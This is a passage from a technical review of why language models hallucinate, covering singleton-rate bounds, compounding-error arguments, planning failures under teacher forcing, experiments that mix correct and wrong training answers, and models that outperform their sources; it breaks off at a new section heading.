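Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". A model that matches error-free text exactly makes no errors, and neither does one that answers "I don't know" to everything. *Why language models hallucinate* gives the more useful example of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. In its web summary of the paper, OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. The bound implies only that a model without errors must have a large calibration term whenever the facts are hard to classify. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, and according to the same paper, benchmark scoring then discourages models from declining.

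The formula also does not show that a model must make errors on facts that appear many times. Nearly every country's capital comes up often, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero. The formula does not apply to systematic facts, because their answers are not independent of each other. For example, a model that has learned to add can work out a sum it has never seen.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee that a model makes no errors, as invented references show. Researchers list their publications on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes, so the singleton rate for references ought to be low. Yet fabricated references were among the best-known failures of early chatbots, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that a model had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since the parameters that store article titles also have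 to store everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops an explanation based on information limits for a closed world, where the model doesn't have to set aside probability for facts it has never seen. That kind of explanation fits invented references better than the singleton rate does.

### Other causes of error

The general bound applies whenever valid and invalid answers are hard to tell apart, which can happen because facts are missing or because the type of model cannot represent the difference. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two prompts are equally common and the only possible answers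 are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong half the time, however much text it trains on.

Present-day models have milder versions of this problem. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Its tokens may split the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, so it does not receive each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Assuming the two models had similar training data, R1's advantage was a better procedure rather than more facts.

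Some answers are too hard to compute. Suppose the training text pairs encrypted messages with their correct decryptions, and a user asks for the decryption of a new message. If there are many possible messages and no feasible method can tell a correct pair from an incorrect one, the bound implies that a calibrated model will get nearly every decryption wrong. The encrypted text determines the correct answer, so this is an extreme case of the limited computation that makes models guess at arithmetic.

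*Why language models hallucinate* briefly discusses two further causes of false statements. One is that a question may be very different from the training text. The paper suggests that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in that text, and that some models may get it wrong as a result. The other is errors in the training text, which models have been known to reproduce. The theorems assume the training text has no errors, so any it does contain should push real error rates above the bounds.

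### Avoiding falsehood and covering the truth

Other theorems concern whether a learner that sees only true examples can avoid errors. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this question in 2024. In their setup, as Das and Srivastava (2026) describe it in *Innovation*, the learner sees strings from an unknown language, meaning some set of valid strings, and nobody tells it when it is wrong. A 1967 result shows that the learner cannot, in general, identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it generates is valid.

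A learner that avoids all errors may have to leave out valid outputs. Suppose it has seen the numbers 8, 16 and 40 and knows that the hidden set is all multiples of 2, all multiples of 4 or all multiples of 8. It can generate new multiples of 8 forever without making a mistake. But if the set is the multiples of 2, it leaves out three quarters of the valid numbers, and trying 12 risks an error. More examples would settle the matter here, but in large enough families of languages some doubt of this kind always remains. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, this work and a 2025 paper by Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas show that, for many large families of languages, a model that goes beyond the examples it has seen must either generate some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones. The second failure is called mode collapse.

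Next-token loss penalises leaving out true documents far more than it penalises giving probability to false ones. A model that puts 20% of its probability on false documents, and divides the rest exactly as the source does, has an extra loss of only −ln 0.8 = 0.223 nats over an entire document. A model that gives zero probability to one true document has an infinite expected loss if the source can produce that document. Someone who wants reliable answers might prefer a model that covers less and is always right, but training on the loss alone will not lead to it.

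### Tests and extensions

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on data whose repetition they could control. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose with the share of facts that appeared once, and the bound permits fewer errors when calibration is poor.

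They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Text with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. Next they deliberately made calibration worse. In one run with T5-Small, where about 28% of the facts were singletons, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times each late in training increased miscalibration and reduced hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct prompts, such as completing a person's birthday, stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

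In T5, a step that made the model's probabilities match the text less closely also made the text it generated more truthful. In GPT-2, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2, which processes text strictly from left to right, than to T5, which has a separate part that reads the whole input at once. The link between singletons and hallucination held in both designs, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that deliberate miscalibration reduces hallucination.

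Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucination altogether by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, and prove that in Kalai and Vempala's setting this rate largely determines the hallucination rate, whether or not the model is calibrated. If at most one in a thousand unseen statements is true, then with 95% probability, at least 98% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones.

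The birthday example shows why a model can make these errors without being calibrated. Suppose the model picks one date for each of the 200 unknown people instead of spreading its probability over all 365. Its calibration term is now almost 20 percentage points, so the earlier bound guarantees nothing, but the model is still wrong about nearly all of the 200. Das and Srivastava describe this as a choice between scattering probability and concentrating it, and both fail when the model has no information about which unseen statements are true.

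The theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce any number of new sums without error. The setting also defines a "fact" as any statement the source could produce, so it has no independent notion of truth.

Das and Srivastava tried to relax this last assumption in an experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate, whether a person or any of four language models judged the output. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment measured whether the output made sense more than whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models, and suggest that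 feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

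## Whether small prediction errors build up over a long answer

The bounds on missing facts treat an answer as a single unit, however long it is. Another argument is about length itself. A model that writes one token at a time has a new chance to go wrong at every token, so a long enough answer should almost always contain a mistake. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this case in March 2023 at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* A year later, in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he wrote it as a formula. If e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens

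$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 0.1% chance of error, 37% of 1,000-token answers are free of error, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.37. At 10,000 tokens, about one answer in 22,000 is free of error. Better training can lower the error rate, but at any fixed rate above zero, the probability of an error-free answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

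### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error chance is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

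Independence between errors matters less than it seems. Let e_t be the chance that token t is wrong given that every earlier token was right. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of all the terms (1 − e_t), whether or not the errors are independent. The argument does depend on e_t staying well above zero throughout the answer. Suppose a proof depends on ten decisions, with a 1% chance of error at each and no chance of error elsewhere. The proof will be correct about 90% of the time, whether it takes 200 tokens to write or 2,000.

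Recovery from errors makes a bigger difference. In Miranda's alternative model, an answer can go off track and has some chance of returning at each step. If an answer that is on track has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each token, and one that is off track has a 1% chance of returning, then about 91% of answers are on track at 1,000 tokens, and the share hardly changes after that. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but reports no results.

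If the set of correct answers includes those in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, only a mistake that the model never corrects counts as an error. LeCun's formula still holds, but e is then the chance of an uncorrected mistake, and we can't calculate that chance from the model's next-token accuracy.

### When the model can match its source

Older work on imitation learning contains a more careful version of LeCun's worry. A model that strays from the expert's path reaches situations its training examples never covered, where it may make mistakes more often. In the worst case, the total number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the sequence.

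Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that training on log loss can avoid this growth. Because token losses add up to the loss of the whole answer, next-token training also fits the distribution of whole answers. They measured the fit by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two sets of probabilities:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

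If the source names Canberra 75% of the time and Sydney 25%, and a model names them 70% and 30% of the time, the distance between the source and the model is 0.056. This distance is always at least as large as the difference in how often the two give any particular kind of answer, which here is 0.05.

Write π* for the source, π̂ for the trained model and Π for the class of models that training can choose from, with |Π| the number of models in it. If Π contains the source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

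$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is now the number of training sequences and each P is a distribution over questions paired with whole answers. The length of the answers does not appear. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state what follows for correctness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r(x,a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r(x,a)]-D_H\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)$$

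Here x is a question, a is a complete answer, and r scores the pair between 0 and 1. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each expectation E is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The formula is a precise form of the claim that a good predictor answers about as well as its source.

For a class of a billion models, 100,000 training sequences and δ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.023. A source that is right 60% of the time therefore yields a model that is right at least 57.7% of the time, whether its answers are ten tokens long or ten thousand. If the source always gives the same answer to the same question, Foster and colleagues prove a tighter limit, under which accuracy drops by at most four times the squared distance, or 0.2 percentage points here.

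LeCun's formula and this theorem are compatible. The formula holds the error per token fixed as answers get longer. The theorem holds the number of training sequences fixed, so longer sequences provide more tokens to learn from. Under these assumptions, the error per token falls enough with length to keep the error per answer constant.

The assumptions are demanding, though. If we count every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters as a separate model, bringing the distance down to 0.1 takes about 2.2 trillion training sequences. LeCun's slides give ten trillion tokens as the size of a language model's whole training set. Finer measures of a class's size require fewer sequences than this crude count, but the example shows how far the simple bound is from a guarantee about real models. The bound would also depend on length again if the models had separate parameters for each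 position, because |Π| would grow with length. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, reuse the same parameters at every position.

Like the perfect-predictor argument, the bound requires that the questions come from the same distribution as in training and that r depend only on the visible text. In the restaurant example, whether an answer is true depends on a menu the model can't see, so a distance of zero guarantees nothing about truth.

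Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate other "expert" networks of the same design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse as the length rose from 50 steps to 500. In a language task, a small transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that each one closed in the right order. With the number of examples fixed, it failed more often on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and a rough measure of the expert's complexity did rise with length. Their explanation is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only an explicit dependence on length. But if longer answers are usually harder as well, users will still see errors grow with length.

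### When the model cannot match its source

No model of limited size is likely to represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when the class Π does not contain the source, which statisticians call misspecification. They compared the model that training picks with the best one available:

$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\left(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)+\varepsilon^2(n)$$

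The last term vanishes as the amount of data grows. The approximation factor C would ideally stay near 1, but for next-token log loss it can grow in proportion to sequence length, and more data does not remove this part of the error.

Training on longer documents can favor a model that gives wrong answers. Suppose 1% of documents are strange, and training can select only one of two models. Model A predicts ordinary documents perfectly but has 2 extra nats of loss per token on the strange ones. Model B predicts the strange documents perfectly, but in every ordinary document it gives the one token that states the answer a probability of 0.00005, which adds about 10 nats of loss. On 100-token documents, A's extra loss averages 2 nats per document and B's about 10, so training selects A. On 1,000-token documents, A's average rises to 20 while B's stays at about 10, so training selects B, which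 almost never answers correctly. Real training can reach far more than two models, so such a stark trade-off would be rare.

Other objectives built from token losses have the same limitation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for some model classes, any method that fits one token position at a time can choose a model whose squared distance from the source exceeds the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. Their construction uses separate parameters for each position, and the best model's squared distance is only 2 to the power of minus the length. At 20 tokens that is about one in a million, so even twenty times as much is negligible. The theorem concerns the worst-case ratio between the two distances and does not establish that errors are large in practice.

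The data contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares models on whole sequences, keeps the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simplified class in which a model learns only how to weight fixed features of the text. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this class can make the factor grow more slowly than every positive power of the length. The result doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm whose factor grows with, say, the square root of the length. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens together and divides the factor by K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K.

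They also doubt that this way of measuring misspecification suits language-model training, where even the best available model may be far from the source.

### When training never finds the plan

The analysis above assumes that training produces a good next-token predictor, which then writes a long answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) constructed a task on which training does not produce one. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a central node. Given the start node at the centre and a goal node at the end of one arm, the model has to write the path between them.

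Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 47, and the arms are 12→5→83→47 and 12→31→9→60. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 83 leads to 47, only 5 leads to 83, and only 12 leads to 5. But in next-token training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens of the answer, which is called teacher forcing. When it predicts 83, it already has "12, 5", so it only needs to look up the edge that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's face. The shortcut works for every node except the one right after the start, which is the only one that requires planning.

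They trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 graphs each, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. All three did about as well as picking an arm at random. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, got entirely right under ordinary training and two variants.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Ordinary training | Earlier answer tokens hidden | Path written backwards |
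|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In the first variant, placeholders replaced the true earlier tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. Without the shortcut, GPT-2 Large solved most of the smaller graphs. But the objective was often too hard to learn. The smaller transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. When the models instead wrote the path from goal to start, they didn't need to plan, and nearly all of them succeeded.

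Two further checks show that this failure comes entirely from the first decision, not from compounding errors. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time. The small transformer also stayed accurate, even on paths of 40 nodes, when they supplied the correct first step.

An error on a single token can make many answers wrong while barely raising the average loss. A model that splits its probability evenly between two arms of a graph, then follows the edges perfectly, has a loss of 0.693 nats on one token and zero on the rest. Over a path of 20 nodes, that averages 0.035 nats per token, yet half the answers are wrong. A perfect predictor would have zero loss and make no mistakes, so the fault lies in training, which fails to find that predictor, rather than in the loss.

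Once the model has learned the shortcut, only one token per example still trains it to plan. If a solution takes five lookups in sequence, with ten possible ways to do each, a learner that gets no training signal until all five are right faces 100,000 combinations. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), models learned the nodes that the shortcut covers, but their accuracy on the first step stayed at chance on new graphs. It rose on the training graphs because the models memorized them. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), transformers can represent a solution, but it was still unknown whether ordinary next-token training can find it.

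In the simplest case, a small change to the training objective is enough. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once from the same preceding text, though the models still wrote their answers one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were given. Models trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. Analysis of a two-layer transformer suggests that this works because the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then trace the path back from there.

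Multi-token training also helped on tasks other than graphs with a shortcut. On binary trees, where every step is a real choice, next-token training improved with more data, but multi-token training did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. The gap between the two methods therefore varies greatly between tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan caution that they did not test very large models or ordinary text.

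### Models that revise their own work

The backwards path is in effect the working for the star-graph problem. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, can produce that path first and then copy it in the right order. Extra tokens can therefore make an answer more reliable, which LeCun's formula does not allow for. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained a small model on shortest-path problems with written working. The model predicted tokens more confidently in inefficient working, which explores and backtracks, than in efficient working.

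Errors can also make later errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun assumed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier turns on a long task, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model became. This happened in larger models too. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier turn was wrong. This is good evidence that reasoning can stop errors from causing more errors, but the experiment didn't measure how often a model goes back and corrects the original mistake. The result also doesn't show the effect of next-token loss alone, since developers train reasoning models further with rewards.

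An outside checker can also reduce the buildup of errors. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, it completes 37% of tasks without a mistake. If a perfect checker catches each error and the model gets one independent second try per step, it completes 99%.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can correct a model that makes occasional mistakes but not one that never learned to plan. This claim is too strong for their own task, where a model that picks among five arms at random will find the right one at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, and a simple program can recognize it. The claim does hold when a plan involves many choices. A model that can't look ahead will guess twenty two-way decisions correctly about once in a million tries.

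## Experiments with training text that mixes right and wrong answers

The training text in the star-graph and bracket tasks was correct, but text from the web is partly wrong. The Canberra example suggests that a perfect predictor would repeat its sources' errors as often as they make them. Trained models are not perfect predictors, so they could favour right or wrong answers in ways we can't predict from the loss formula. Some researchers test this by writing the training text themselves, so they can control how much of it is wrong and in what way.

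### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The models in that experiment had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and related experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion.

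The obvious test is to see which of two solutions the model considers more probable, but this is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong solutions. A model that has learned only these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. If c is the probability of the correct solution and the w's are the probabilities of the m wrong ones, the correct solution's share is

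$$\frac{c}{c+w_1+w_2+\dots+w_m}$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the errors take.

When the errors were random, the correct solutions had a share of 59.0% at 86 million parameters. Their share was 77.6% when compared only with the one wrong solution in the training text, which makes the advantage over 50% look three times as large. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, but these scores don't mean that the models favored errors. When Krestnikov trained a model of that size on text without wrong solutions, it scored only 64.1% on a similar measure, because it gave probability to wrong strings it had never seen. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7% on that measure.

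The advantage disappeared when every error of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Correct solutions then had a share of 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which makes a string more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7% to 49.3%. In another experiment, a false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Correct solutions had a 55.6% share in that experiment at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference.

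Consistent errors had a larger effect when they were more frequent. The smallest model preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors were less damaging. When solutions with random errors outnumbered correct ones four to one, the correct solutions still had a 36.1% share at 86 million parameters, compared with a neutral value of 20%.

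Krestnikov also tested errors that look random but follow a pattern. Each wrong result was the right product plus one of ten fixed offsets, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset. Models can learn this rule. The table gives the share of correct solutions in larger models. A share within about a point of 50% is neutral.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | Learnable selector |
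|---|---|---|---|
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 43.4% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

A share below 50% could mean that the model leaned towards the false pattern, or only that it was less sure of its arithmetic, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had a 65.1% share when compared only with the wrong solution that the pattern selects. The experiment shows that correct solutions lose the advantage they have over random errors once a model can predict the errors from the problem.

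Under greedy decoding, 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. A similar gap appeared at every model size, even where the summed share did not favor correct solutions. Random errors spread the probability of error across many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one without having more than half of the total probability.

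A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for consistent errors. When Krestnikov replaced names according to a fixed scheme, such as changing every "France" to "Japan", models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. With random replacements, models preferred the original about 70% of the time, but that figure is uninformative because a model that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original nearly every time.

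The latest version of the paper withdraws the evidence for the explanation in its title. Krestnikov had argued that training favours correct answers because one true rule takes less information to store than many unrelated errors. The main evidence was that models preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs when errors followed one false rule, but in 79% when they followed two. With the wrong answers' probabilities added together, the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the increase came from splitting the wrong probability between two answers. A second test, using false rules that take more information to store, failed in the same way. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and not as something they measured.

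### Inferring whether a document is truthful

In Krestnikov's main corpus, nothing before a solution indicates whether it will be right. Real documents often contain clues, since a page with one false claim may be more likely to contain another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studies what a model learns from such clues. Each document in the study contains two statements. In a truthful document both statements are correct, and in any other document the answer in each statement is picked at random from the possible answers.

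Suppose 80% of documents are truthful and there are ten possible answers. A random pick is right a tenth of the time, so the first statement is correct in 80% + 2% = 82% of documents. The probability that the second is also correct is then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.82}+\frac{0.02}{0.82}\times 0.1\approx 0.98$$

If the first statement is wrong, the document can't be truthful, so the second is correct only 10% of the time. A perfect predictor therefore samples the right answer about 98% of the time after a true statement and 10% after a false one.

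A predictor that ignores the first statement and always assigns 82% probability to the right second answer has an average loss of 0.867 nats on the second answer, compared with 0.541 for the perfect predictor. When answers are sampled, both predictors are right 82% of the time overall. Under greedy decoding, the predictor with the higher loss is always right, while the perfect predictor picks among ten equally likely answers whenever the first statement was false. Here a model lowers its loss by learning to recognise false documents and continue them accordingly.

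The trained networks went through these two stages in order. In the main experiment, 99% of documents were truthful and there were 512 possible answers. A one-layer transformer memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches, and at that point it gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activations began to differ enough between true and false documents for a linear classifier to tell them apart. At about the same time, the probability it gave to the correct answer after a false statement fell. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences developed the same way.

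Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct completion about 4.6 times less probable. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to make the correct completion more probable again. This suggests that the false context was suppressing a fact the model could still retrieve.

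The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real documents is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means that the text presents an event as not having happened, so accurate denials count too. The setup also defines the true answer as the one that recurs in the training text, so a mistake shared by most documents would be indistinguishable from the truth.

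Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors into more and less truthful types, called personas. They tested this with invented arithmetic symbols that each had a true and a false meaning. Every equation in the training text started with a label for its author. One author used three symbols correctly and never used a fourth. The model predicted that this author would use the fourth correctly too when the training text included other authors who were reliable on all four. In a comparison run, each of the other authors was right about only two symbols, and the model predicted a wrong answer for the reliable author because the most similar of the others was wrong about the fourth.

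Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same benchmark, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. Since the new questions required different facts, the training must have changed which kind of answer the model gave. The model may have shifted towards a truthful persona in general, or it may have learned that "no" is often the correct answer on this benchmark. On a different set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

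Writing style is one clue to an author's type. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented biographies that gave each person two conflicting sets of facts, with five texts for each set. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts 64% of the time, and facts from correctly spelled texts over those from misspelled ones 60% of the time. In another model family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. When Li and colleagues attributed facts to made-up newspapers, the model came to favour the newspapers whose other reports agreed with more of the training text. Such a clue helps when the majority is right, but it also gives extra weight to errors in formal, well-edited text.

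### Models that outperform their sources

A model trained on many people's answers can do better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved when this is possible for a perfect predictor of k sources who all answer the same questions equally often. The predictor's distribution is the average of theirs, so the expected score R of its sampled answers is the average of their scores:

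$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

Plain sampling scores the average of its sources, so it can't beat the best one. As the temperature falls, sampling approaches a majority vote among the sources. If that vote scores higher than the best source, sampling does too at any low enough temperature.

Whether the vote is better depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a question has ten possible answers and 30% of the training text gives the right one. The table shows how often a perfect predictor answers correctly at different temperatures, first with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers and then with all the errors on a single wrong answer.

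| Temperature | Right, with scattered errors | Right, with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 3% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Scattered errors can therefore average out, while a shared error stays and gets worse as the temperature falls.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training 50-million-parameter models on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, excluding players rated above a cap. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of the chess program Stockfish from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as the theory would predict if weak players make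 different blunders at critical moments.

The researchers suggest that the 1500 model failed because random mistakes roughly account for the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the gap between 1500 and 2000. Moves in common positions were less varied in the data with the higher cap, which fits this explanation, but the comparison leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur only once. The results also partly support the commenter titotal, who expected a model trained on human games to lose to Stockfish, since the 1000 model had only an estimated 40% chance of winning against the easiest Stockfish setting in the study.

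According to *Transcendence*, a majority vote helps only if the sources' errors are largely uncorrelated. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using GPT-2 and a large set of invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had independent wrong beliefs about the rest. After fine-tuning on the experts' writing, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

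Sources can also differ in what they write about, a case that Zhang and colleagues' proof excludes. Suppose one writer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and another is the reverse, so each is right about half the questions. If each writes 90% of the text in the field they are right about, a perfect predictor is right 90% of the time, even when sampling at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor of two sources can beat both in this way only if the source who writes more on a question tends to be the one who is better at it.

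They present this as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-experts share. In their experiment, models reached near-perfect accuracy when there were enough specialists who wrote mainly about what they knew, even if each knew only 1% of the facts. But the procedure they describe generated each specialist's errors separately, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of specialization than for overcoming a shared misconception.

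A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, finding the birthplace of a company's founder might require one expert who knew who founded the company and another who knew where that person was born. Llama 3.2 1B answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Neither voting nor choosing the right expert can explain the answers it gave without that step, because nobody in the training text had stated them.

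### Lowering the temperature of whole answers

Ordinary temperature works on one token at a time, which can make a good answer less likely. In the earlier example, two answers start with token A and have a probability of 0.3 each, and a third starts with B and has a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 0.25, sampling token by token produces the B answer only 16% of the time, because A is the more likely first token. If we instead raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescale, the B answer has a 61% probability.

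Doing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers, so researchers approximate it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a method that repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and tends to keep the more probable version. It reports that a base model using this method matched, and sometimes outperformed, a leading reinforcement-learning method on single-attempt reasoning.

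Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power sampling methods do not reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Keeping the most probable partial answers reproduced most of the gains. When they fine-tuned models to match the distribution more closely, the models were more accurate than with ordinary low-temperature sampling only if the base model already suited the task reasonably well. Favouring probable answers can't help much on questions where a model's most probable answers are wrong.

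### How far the results extend to large models

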